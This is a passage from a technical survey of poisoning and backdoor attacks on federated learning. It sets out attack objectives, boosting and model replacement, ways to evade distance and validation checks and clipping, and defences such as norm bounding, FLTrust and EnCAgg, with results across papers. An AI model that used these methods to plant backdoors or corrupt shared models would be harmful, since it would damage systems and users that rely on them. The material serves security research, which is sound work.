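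If each client had to give a zero-knowledge proof that its update follows from a dataset it committed to in advance, a Byzantine client could still poison its data but could no longer send an arbitrary update. The proof would not reveal the data. The server would still have to decide what to do about the two clients at 1, since a valid proof does not show that the data are honest.

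## How much accuracy can attackers destroy in realistic federated systems?

Estimates of how much accuracy untargeted attacks destroy range from less than one percentage point to nearly all of it. Most papers that propose attacks let the attacker control about 20% of the clients, while the best-known criticism of those papers puts a realistic share at 0.1% or less. Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker has to take over real phones or can register fake ones.

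### Pushing the model backwards

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the choice of false updates into an optimisation problem that the attackers solve again in every round. Let $w^{\text{hon}}$ be the next shared model if every client is honest, and $w^{\text{att}}$ the next model under attack. For each parameter $j$, let $s_j$ be $+1$ if honest training would raise the parameter and $-1$ if it would lower it. The attackers choose their updates to reach

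$$\max\ \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\,\bigl(w^{\text{hon}}_j - w^{\text{att}}_j\bigr) .$$

If honest training would raise a parameter from 1.0 to 1.2 and the attackers bring it down to 0.9, that parameter adds 0.3 to the sum. Fang and colleagues also tried pushing the model as far as possible in any direction. That worked against Krum, but against the median and the trimmed mean it did much less harm than pushing parameters opposite to the direction of honest training.

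They prove that the best attack against the trimmed mean is to send values just outside the honest range, on the side that opposes training. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the honest values for a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If honest training would raise the parameter, the attackers send the 20 lowest values. The server discards these along with the 20 highest values, all of them honest, and the average of the rest is about $0.42\sigma$ too low. Under the same attack, the median is about $0.31\sigma$ too low.

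These shifts don't contradict any theorem, because both results still lie between honest values. Fang and colleagues point out that the guarantees for these rules leave out constant factors. With $s$ examples per client, errors of $1/\sqrt{s}$ and $100/\sqrt{s}$ satisfy the same guarantee but can lead to very different accuracies.

They tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge sees every client's data and model. They consider this case unrealistic but useful as an upper limit on the threat. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and models of the clients it controls, and uses them to estimate which way training will go and how widely the honest clients' values vary.

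All 100 clients took part in every round, 20 of them Byzantine, and they held different mixtures of classes. The table gives test errors in percent for neural networks on MNIST and on a set of microscope images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients:

| Task | Rule | No attack | Wrong labels only | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
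| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| MNIST | Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Tissue images | Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| Tissue images | Trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| Tissue images | Median | 17 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as much damage as those with full knowledge in most of these tests. Krum did worst, as it had under Baruch and colleagues' attack.

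Fang and colleagues also tried a defence for servers that hold some validation data. The server computes the next model with and without each update, and removes the updates that most increase the loss on that data. This worked in some tests against the trimmed-mean attack but not against the Krum attack.

### No further away than an honest client

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, looked for attacks that work even if the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule. Their attackers start from the average $\bar V$ of the honest updates and move away from it in a harmful direction $p$, such as the direction opposite to $\bar V$:

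$$V = \bar V + \gamma\, p .$$

They make $\gamma$ as large as they can without making $V$ look unusual. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks differ in how they define unusual. In Min-Max, the false update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \|V - V_i\| \ \le\ \max_{i,j} \|V_i - V_j\| .$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

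$$\sum_i \|V - V_i\|^2 \ \le\ \max_i \sum_j \|V_i - V_j\|^2 .$$

The Min-Sum condition has a simpler form. The sum of squared distances from a point to the honest updates equals their number times the squared distance from that point to $\bar V$, plus a constant. The constant is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\|V - \bar V\| \ \le\ \max_i \|V_i - \bar V\| .$$

The false update can therefore lie as far from the honest average as the most unusual honest client does. A server that filters updates only by this distance cannot exclude the attackers without excluding that client. If honest updates differ only by independent noise in many parameters, both attacks allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter, the size Baruch and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

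Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested model poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. Attackers who saw no honest client's updates reduced accuracy by up to 44.5 percentage points without knowing the server's aggregation rule and by up to 45.6 points with attacks fitted to it, so a server gains little by keeping its rule secret. The paper reports reductions of 30.0 points for Baruch and colleagues' attack and 11.8 points for Fang and colleagues'.

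The attack by Fang and colleagues also did much less harm on MNIST when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested it than in the original tests. With a fully informed attacker and a server using a trimmed mean, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points instead of 17. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the difference to the data, which was similar across clients in their test but varied between clients in the original. Their own attack lowered accuracy by 11.0 points in the same test.

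They also explain that attackers can defeat the validation defence by making all the false updates enormous. The robust rule inside the defence then discards these updates whether or not the server leaves one out, so leaving out a false update changes the result no more than leaving out an honest one. All updates therefore get almost the same score and some false ones remain, any one of which is large enough to ruin the model. In their tests of the version built on the trimmed mean, accuracy fell to random guessing on every dataset.

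Shejwalkar and Houmansadr based their own defence, divide-and-conquer, on the fact that colluding attackers push in a common direction. Like the filter of Lee and colleagues, it removes the updates that lie furthest along the direction of greatest variation. The worst attack on it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for what seems to have been the best earlier rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed that attack specifically against their defence, which makes the result more convincing. However, the proof assumes that clients hold similar data. On handwriting data sorted by writer, the defence was clearly better than older rules only when the attackers could not see honest updates.

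### How many phones can an attacker control?

Six months after publishing these attacks, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr wrote *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) with two researchers at Google, questioning whether anyone could carry the attacks out. Google's Gboard keyboard has about one billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to have 25% of the clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a model poisoner could control at most 0.01% of the clients in such a system, because the attacker has to break into each phone and change its software. They set the limit for a data poisoner at 0.1%, because that attacker only has to feed the phone bad examples. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from a count of compromised devices. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million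 and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion, not including the work of modifying them and avoiding detection. A large company or a government could afford the smaller sum.

They add that someone with so many hacked phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a much larger share of clients, but could probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

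Their experiments used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server drew 25 or 50 at random in each round. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records in 100 classes. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies, in percent, for plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
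|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Model poisoning did more harm than data poisoning while using a tenth as many clients. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, though, because the results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. Their paper also calls a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a deployed system, since a competitor could benefit from it. By that standard, the 9-point loss on Purchase is serious.

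The accuracy measure also favors plain averaging, because it takes the highest accuracy reached in any round. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 drawn per round, the server would draw an attacker about 2.5 times on average in the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test, and at least once in about 92% of runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues confirm that a single enormous vector from an attacker stops all further learning, but a model that did well before the attacker first appeared still counts as nearly undamaged. An operator could get the same protection by saving earlier models and going back to the best one, and would easily notice a model that had suddenly dropped to random guessing.

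Their small rounds also affect how often an attacker takes part. A server that draws 50 clients will include one of these attackers in about 0.5% of rounds. According to the paper, real systems draw up to 5,000 clients, which would raise that share to about 39%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that larger rounds make model poisoning worse under plain averaging. Their results are consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one client can control an average, because that proof applies to a client who takes part in the round.

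Their evidence for simple defences is much stronger. In norm bounding, the server shortens every update that is longer than a limit and then averages, which amounts to centred clipping around zero and takes about as much computation as plain averaging. With up to 1% of clients malicious, attacks on norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests. Random sampling of clients explains much of this. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50, about 60% of rounds include no attacker and only 1.4% include three or more. In a longer test, where 0.1% of clients attacked for 5,000 rounds, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm bounding.

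With 10% of clients malicious, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST, even though only the trimmed mean had a convergence theorem. A server can limit data poisoning by capping the number of examples each client may use. When a malicious client had up to 100 times as many examples as an ordinary one, data poisoning did almost no harm under any of the robust rules.

For federations of banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated data poisoning by a small share of the customers or patients and found no effect, even under plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning in this setting. They argue that organisations bound by contract, with professionally maintained software, are unlikely to attack or to let an outsider do so for long. This judgement about institutions may be right, but random sampling would offer no protection against a hospital that did turn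 malicious.

### Registering fake clients

Cao and Gong replied in *MPAF* (2022) that an attacker does not need to hack any phones, because free Android emulators let one computer imitate many phones that the attacker fully controls. These fake clients have no real training data. The attacker knows only the shared models that the server sends out, not the aggregation rule or the learning rate. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) therefore places the method at the simplest end of a range of attacks that differ in cost and impact.

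The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random parameters, and tries to bring the final shared model as close to it as possible:

$$\min\ \|w_T - w'\| .$$

In each round, every fake client sends a greatly enlarged vector that points from the current model towards a fixed target, $w'$. Cao and Gong kept the target fixed because pushes in changing directions can cancel out. They compared this attack with sending random noise and with reversing the model's most recent change, neither of which did much harm when the server used a robust aggregation rule.

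One study used 1,000 real clients and three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase. Under plain averaging, adding fake clients equal to 1% of the real ones reduced accuracy to random guessing. On Purchase with a trimmed mean, 10% fake clients reduced accuracy by 32% and 25% reduced it by 49%, even though the server knew how many fake clients there were and trimmed accordingly. The noise and reversal attacks reduced it by at most 4%. The damage was about the same whether the server sampled 1% of the clients per round or used all of them.

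Norm bounding helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, the server limited the length of the updates and then took a trimmed mean. The best accuracy under attack across all the limits tried was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack. A stricter limit weakened the fake updates but also shortened the honest ones, so the model learned less.

An attacker using fake clients doesn't have to break into phones, but still needs many clients. For an app with a billion users, 1% means ten million emulated phones, while for an app with 100,000 users it means only 1,000. Cao and Gong did not test whether an attacker could register ten million. Shejwalkar and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a deployed system keeps fake clients out, and argued that a company that can't should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Android has services that check whether an app is running on a genuine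 device. Neither paper measured how many fake clients would pass such a check, so this part of the dispute is unresolved.

Cao and Gong also object to the claim that plain averaging is robust because attackers are rarely selected. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that an attacker selected near the end of training can spoil the final model even if its chance of selection was small.

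### Why some attacks cancel themselves out

An attack can succeed in individual rounds and still fail over the whole of training. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how much the direction of malicious updates changes from one round to the next. They trained on MNIST, combined client updates with a trimmed mean, and added fake clients equal to 20% of the real ones. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of the signs in the false updates changed per round for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% changed per round, close to the 50% expected if the direction were random, and the model recovered.

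Cao and Gong's attack changed more than 35% of its signs in every round, even though its target was fixed. One likely reason is that a large push can carry a parameter past its value in $w'$, so the next push has to go the other way.

Xie, Fang and Gong therefore keep the direction itself fixed. Their attack, PoisonedFL, starts by drawing a random list $u$ of plus and minus signs, one for each parameter, and never changes it. If $F_t$ is the server's aggregate in round $t$, the attackers want

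$$\max\ \Bigl\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t\Bigr\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t\Bigr) = u .$$

A network loses its accuracy if its parameters move far enough in almost any random direction, so the attacker doesn't need to choose an especially harmful one. The attack relies on small shifts adding up over many rounds. Özfatura and colleagues found the same effect when they reversed the shifts every round, which made them harmless.

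The attackers don't know the defence, but they can tell whether it is stopping them. If the server ignored their updates, about half of the parameters would move in the direction of $u$ by chance. In a model with a million parameters, the chance that more than 50.12% would do so is only about 1%, so the attackers can detect even a slight influence on the shared model. When they detect none over the past 50 rounds, they make their updates smaller and harder to filter.

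Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL on five datasets, with plain averaging and eight defences. Their main tests had 1,200 real clients and 240 fake ones, and the server drew 10% of the clients each round. PoisonedFL raised the error by between 15.8 and 90.7 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the model was close to random guessing or worse. On MNIST with a trimmed mean, the error was 2.1% without an attack, 5.7% under Fang and colleagues' attack, 11.3% under Cao and Gong's, and 88.7% under PoisonedFL. Fang and colleagues' attack did worse than PoisonedFL even though it had access to every honest update.

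On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the real ones were enough to defeat every defence except FLAME, which groups similar updates and discards outliers, and Multi-Krum. That share is much smaller than most attack papers assume, but 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for hacked phones.

An unchanging direction should also make the attackers easier to catch. Xie, Fang and Gong tested a server that looks for clients whose signs never change, and it identified the fake clients accurately. It stopped working once the attackers randomly flipped more than about 8% of their signs in each round, and they could still ruin the model. The test also needs several updates from the same client, so a server that draws each phone only rarely could hardly use it. Client momentum, the standard defence against small pushes in a constant direction, is not among the eight defences and would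 be hard to use with phones for the same reason. Xie, Fang and Gong say that both their attack and earlier ones are harder to apply to verified institutions such as banks and hospitals.

### Attackers that never communicate

All the attacks so far need a central controller, or at least clients that exchange information. *XFED* removes that requirement. In its scenario, malware infects many phones and then acts on each one separately. Each infected client trains honestly and then shifts its result by an amount it estimates from past changes in the shared model. It has access to its own data and the shared models, but not to other clients' updates or the aggregation rule.

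The more successful of the two versions shifts a client's result in the direction opposite to the result itself. In *XFED*'s formulas, that result is the client's whole retrained model, so the opposite direction is towards zero for every parameter. All clients start a round from the same model and end it with similar ones, so if the experiments follow the formulas, the attackers push in almost the same direction without coordinating.

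*XFED* reports tests on six datasets. Most tests used 40 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20% of them malicious. One test simulated 50,000 clients, with the server selecting 500 per round. On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy by between 7 and 81 percentage points, depending on the defence. It still defeated five of the defences, including FLAME, when only 5% of clients were malicious.

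*XFED* comes from a different research group, so its tests also provide a check on PoisonedFL, and the two papers' results disagree sharply. The table gives the loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in percentage points, with about 20% malicious clients in both papers. Under FLTrust, the server trains on its own small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own.

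| Aggregation rule | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie, Fang and Gong | PoisonedFL, tested in *XFED* | *XFED*'s own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.0 | 74.0 | 55.3 |
| Median | 67.1 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.0 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 62.5 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| FLAME | 56.0 | 4.1 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 71.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The two papers agree only about plain averaging. The length of training may explain much of their disagreement. *XFED*'s run lasted 250 rounds, while Xie, Fang and Gong trained for more than 2,000 rounds in their MNIST measurements. PoisonedFL's effect accumulates over rounds, so a shorter run gives it less time to move the model. *XFED* also used a different network, and 40 clients with similar data instead of 1,200 with different data. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

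Results for the older attack by Fang and colleagues vary just as widely. On MNIST with a trimmed mean and roughly 20% malicious clients, the attack lowered accuracy by 17 points in their own tests with full knowledge, 1.2 in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's, 3.5 in Xie, Fang and Gong's, and 21.3 in *XFED*. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attributed their low figure to the similarity of their clients' data, but the clients in *XFED* also had similar data. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging an attack unless it is reported with the network, the data and the number of rounds.

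*XFED* rejects the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Its experiments do not settle this, because most of them assume that 20% of clients are malicious, and none assumes less than 1%. An attacker who needs no control server avoids one way of getting caught, but would still have to infect a fifth of the phones. *XFED* argues that malware could spread that far, but does not estimate how likely this is.

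### Defences that start from trusted clients or data

FLTrust did best in *XFED*'s tests, where the paper's stronger attack never lowered its accuracy by more than 9 points. *XFED* recommends FLTrust for any server that can collect a small clean dataset, and Multi-Krum for other servers if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. The clean dataset has to resemble the clients' data. On the Purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the server's data became more biased towards some classes. Holding data on the server also weakens a main reason for using federated learning. FLTrust failed completely against PoisonedFL in Xie, Fang and Gong's longer runs, so its good results in *XFED* may depend on short training.

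Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, replace the clean dataset with a few trusted clients. The server has to know at least two clients that are certainly honest, but not how many are malicious. They also consider attackers that behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust, so that the number of false updates keeps changing. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
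2. It groups nearby points, using the distance between two trusted clients to decide what counts as near.
3. It generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group and groups everything again, so that unusual honest clients can join.
4. It averages the real updates in the honest group.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that the method beat the defences they compared it with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of malicious clients. It relies on false updates differing more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. Min-Max and Min-Sum attackers avoid this by keeping the overall distance between their updates and honest ones within the range found among honest updates. The method could still catch them if their common push stands out in the two directions the server examines, as it did for divide-and-conquer. A federation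 of hospitals could plausibly name two honest members. An app developer could enrol some of its own phones, but their data might not resemble ordinary users' data.

### From test datasets to deployed systems

The accuracy losses in this dispute come from tests on fairly small classifiers of images, shopping records and motion-sensor readings. They do not measure how much damage the same attacks would do when clients jointly fine-tune a large language model, or when volunteers train one over the open internet. Outsiders cannot repeat those tests under real conditions even for Gboard, which predicts words with a much smaller language model, because the datasets of deployed systems are proprietary, as Shejwalkar and colleagues note.

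Neither side bases its argument on a documented attack against a deployed federated system. *XFED* describes step by step how malware might poison Gboard, but presents this as hypothetical. Its real examples are Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. They show that malware can spread quietly and hit specific targets, but none of them interfered with federated training.

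## What if the attacker wants training to succeed?

Bhagoji and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one client and wants the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, who want a model that works badly, this one needs the model to work well so that an operator will deploy it. Even if the sandal were one of the 10,000 clothing pictures in the Fashion-MNIST test set, mislabeling it would lower test accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

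### Why the attacker scales up its update

A client can't use gradient descent to maximise the number of inputs that the model mislabels, because that number changes in jumps. Instead, it gives its chosen inputs $x_j$ the wrong labels $c_j$ and lowers the model's loss $\ell$ on them. It also has to guess what the other clients will send. The simplest guess is that they send nothing, so the client looks for an update $\Delta$ that achieves

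$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{r} \ell(x_j, c_j;\ w_t + q\,\Delta) ,$$

where $q$ is the client's weight in the average. With ten equal clients, $q = 1/10$.

Averaging shrinks the client's update to a tenth of its size, while nine honest clients train the model to recognise sandals correctly. The attacker therefore trains privately until it reaches parameters $\tilde w$ that mislabel the sandal, and sends

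$$\Delta = \lambda\,(\tilde w - w_t), \qquad \lambda = \frac1q .$$

Bhagoji and colleagues call this boosting. It is the one-client attack on an average, except that the attacker does not cancel the honest updates.

In their test with one attacker among ten clients, the shared model gave the sandal the wrong label with 0.99 confidence by round 4 and still converged to good accuracy. Minimising the formula above without multiplying the result worked in only four of ten rounds and took about four times as long as an honest client's training.

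Without boosting, wrong labels had no effect on the shared model, even when the malicious client's data included 1,000 added copies of the sandal labelled as a sneaker. Boosting that client's update damaged the model's overall accuracy, because it scaled up everything the client had learned along with the mistake.

### How the attacker passes the server's checks

Standard federated learning doesn't check for such an update, but a server could add two checks, and the boosted attack would fail both. First, the server could add the client's update alone to the current model and reject it if the result is much less accurate on validation data than a model built from everyone else's updates. Second, it could compare the update's distances to all the others with the distances between honest updates.

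Bhagoji and colleagues therefore added a term to the attacker's objective for each check:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{r} \ell(x_j, c_j;\ w_t + \Delta) \;+\; L_m(w_t + \Delta) \;+\; \rho\,\|\Delta - \bar\Delta_{t-1}\| .$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss on the client's own, correctly labelled data. Minimizing it keeps validation accuracy high. The last term keeps the update close to $\bar\Delta_{t-1}$, the other clients' average update in the previous round, which the attacker can work out from the change in the shared model. The factor $\lambda$ now boosts only the part of the objective that causes the mistake.

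With a 10% threshold for the accuracy check, this update passed in 10 of 15 rounds. Another version alternates between the goals. It takes a step towards the mistake, boosts that step, then takes ten steps to improve the other two terms. It stayed close to the honest clients in both accuracy and distance throughout training. The mistake took slightly longer to appear, with a confidence of 0.17 in round 2 and 0.88 in round 4. When the attacker also used the previous round to predict the honest updates, confidence reached 1.0 by round 4.

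The extra terms matter more on some tasks. On census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the simple attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. The alternating attack kept accuracy at 84%, and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.7.

### One client against Krum and the median

Krum's theorem allows for three attackers among ten clients, but one was enough to make the model learn the mistake while converging to a good accuracy. Krum chose the alternating attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Because Krum returns a single update instead of an average, the attacker needed a boost of only 2.

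When the server used the coordinate-wise median, the attacker sent its update without boosting it. The model again converged, and its confidence in the wrong label was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The median restricts each parameter to the range of honest values, but one client can still shift all the parameters at once. If the nine honest values for a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a tenth client can move the median by up to about $0.14\sigma$.

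However, the attacker has to match its method to the aggregation rule. The alternating version failed against the median. The simple version got past Krum, which chose its update in 34 of 40 rounds, but accuracy then became extremely low. El Mhamdi and colleagues had claimed that one malicious client could ruin a model under Krum, but they had not tested this with fewer than nine. This result supports their claim, but it counts as a failed attack for Bhagoji and colleagues, whose attacker wants training to succeed.

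They add that the assumptions behind both convergence theorems do not generally hold for neural networks, so these results do not refute the theorems. Their main tests all used small networks, clients with similar data, and an attacker that took part in every round.

### Planting a backdoor in a single round

An attacker who controls a phone may get only one chance to submit an update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs only one round. The attacker trains a complete model $w'$ that does the main task well but also contains a backdoor, then scales up its whole difference from the current global model, $w' - w_t$. To control the average, a single client would normally need to know the honest updates. Near convergence these mostly cancel out and the attacker can ignore them, so the attack works best when honest training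 is going well.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes backdoors that respond to ordinary, unaltered inputs. For example, an image classifier labels cars with racing stripes as birds, and a keyboard completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". After one malicious update, the model gave the attacker's answer on such inputs almost 100% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training the model.

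In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, an attacker that controlled eight of them reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server drew 100 clients per round, so it would have picked one of the eight in about one round in a hundred. An attacker that only poisoned its data needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) according to its results section.

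Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that boosting only the mistake makes the model forget it quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues object that replacing the whole model works only once it has nearly converged. Each group's experiments partly support the other's criticism. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, when the server drew ten of 100 clients per round, the sandal mistake was absent in some rounds without the attacker. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, word-prediction backdoors planted very early in training soon disappeared, while those planted after 1,000 rounds lasted a long time. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still notes that a single client's backdoor may fade, and calls model replacement less realistic in practical systems.

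### Backdoors within the honest spread

Bulyan and the trimmed mean would discard a strongly boosted value, so Baruch and colleagues adapted their attack, which makes only small changes, to plant a backdoor. The attackers train a backdoored model while penalising distance from the honest average, then clip each parameter to within $z$ standard deviations of that average. With $z = 0.2$, the shift is much smaller than in their attack to stop training from improving.

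They tested two kinds of backdoor with 12 attackers among 51 clients. One makes the model mislabel a single image, which succeeded more than 95% of the time. The other makes it assign class 0 to any picture with a bright square in the corner. The figures below, in percent, are for CIFAR-10:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy with single-image backdoor | Accuracy with square backdoor | Pictures with the square that the model puts in class 0 |
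|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.4 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 57.9 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 54.4 | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 54.2 | 51.9 | 84.3 |

Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack and up to 7.7 points lower with the backdoors. Krum and Bulyan may have caused some of that drop, since both discard many honest updates and the baseline apparently used plain averaging. On MNIST, the square triggered the backdoor in at least 99.9% of pictures under all three robust rules, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

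Plain averaging again resisted the attack best because it diluted the small shift. But with $z = 1$ and more weight on the backdoor, the square triggered it on every MNIST picture even under averaging. Baruch and colleagues think a server training a new model wouldn't find the lost accuracy suspicious.

### Why a convergence guarantee allows the error

Suppose a share $p$ of the honest data consists of inputs like those the attacker wants to control. The loss then splits into two parts:

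$$L(w) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{rest}}(w) + p\,L_{\text{rare}}(w) .$$

Suppose $p$ is one in 100,000. If the model's loss on the rare inputs is 10, it typically gives the correct label a probability of about one in 22,000, yet this adds only 0.0001 to $L$. Similarly, if the gradient on the rare inputs alone has length 10, it adds at most 0.0001 to the length of the full gradient. A theorem that guarantees a small gradient therefore barely constrains how the model behaves on these inputs.

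A guarantee of convergence to the lowest loss is much stronger, but it helps only if it is extremely precise. Suppose the lowest possible loss is zero and training provably ends within $\varepsilon$ of it. The loss on the rare inputs is then at most $\varepsilon/p$. Guaranteeing that this loss stays below 0.69, where the correct label has a probability of one half, requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.000007. When clients hold different data, the unavoidable error will often be larger than that.

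If the trigger never appears in honest data, $p$ is zero and $L$ does not depend on how the model labels inputs that contain the trigger. A sufficiently flexible model can reach the global minimum and still give those inputs any label the attacker wants.

A guarantee about the parameters would rule out more attacks. For example, a linear classifier scores an input $x$ by $w \cdot x$ and chooses the label by the sign. If training ends within a distance $r$ of the best parameters $w^*$, the score of each input differs from the best model's score by at most $r\|x\|$. The trained model therefore gives the same label as the best model whenever the best model's score is further than this from zero, whether or not the input contains a trigger. Yin and colleagues' bound for strongly convex losses is of this type. A neural network has many equally good parameter settings, so there is no single $w^*$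 from which to measure the distance.

### Clipping and noise

Boosting requires a long update, so an obvious defence is norm bounding, also called clipping, which limits the length of each update to $M$. With 30 clients per round, one attacker can then move the average by at most $M/30$. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, knew the limit, and trained its update to stay within it.

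With one attacker in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on accuracy. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model made up much of the difference. The attack was less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

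The defence had some help from the honest clients. Sun and colleagues deliberately gave some of them correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, and these clients could repair the damage. The paper gives no method for choosing the limit, and Sun and colleagues thought better attacks might exist.

Later tests of clipping and noise were less favourable. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found that clipping with noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to 16%. But on Reddit comments, clipping alone left three backdoors with success rates of about 60% to 70%, and adding noise lowered two of them only to 57% and 55%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that their word-prediction backdoor survived clipping and noise if attackers made up 5% of the clients in a round. Stricter settings stopped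 the backdoor but greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest clients can repair a backdoor only if they have examples of the inputs it affects. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses inputs that hardly anyone has. It calls these edge cases and defines them as inputs whose probability under the data distribution is at most some small $p$. In one test, the attacker trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none from that airline. In another test, the attacker used handwritten 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records.

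The attacker trains its model on a mix of edge cases and ordinary examples. To get past clipping, the attacker moves this model back within the permitted distance of the shared model whenever it exceeds that distance. If averaging would still dilute the backdoor, the attacker also boosts the update as far as the limit allows.

When an attacker took part in one of every ten rounds, carefully tuned attacks of this kind got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and weak noise. Krum even strengthened the attack, since it sometimes rejected honest updates and accepted the malicious one. An attacker that only poisoned its data also got past clipping and the geometric median, but generally not Krum. The test with 1,000 mislabelled sandals had a different result, probably because every honest client in it had correctly labelled sandals to train on. Wang and colleagues confirmed that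 the backdoors became weaker as honest clients were given more correctly labelled edge cases.

They also argue that backdoors are unavoidable in principle. Many networks have adversarial examples, inputs that the network mislabels after a tiny change. The theorem turns such a change to an input into a change to one layer's weights. The altered weights leave the layer's output the same for every ordinary example $x$ and shift it for each edge case as the tiny change would have done. If adversarial examples exist within a distance $\epsilon$ of the $k$ edge cases, the weights need to change by at most

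$$\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the layer's response to every example.

The theorem requires these responses to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the layer would need at least 50,000 neurons. The theorem also proves only that backdoored weights exist near the original ones, not that an attacker can move the shared model to those weights under a given aggregation rule.

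A second result is that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The proof concerns whether a network agrees exactly with a correct labelling function on every possible input. A defender looking for likely backdoors in a typical network faces a different problem, which may be easier.

### Certificates for single predictions

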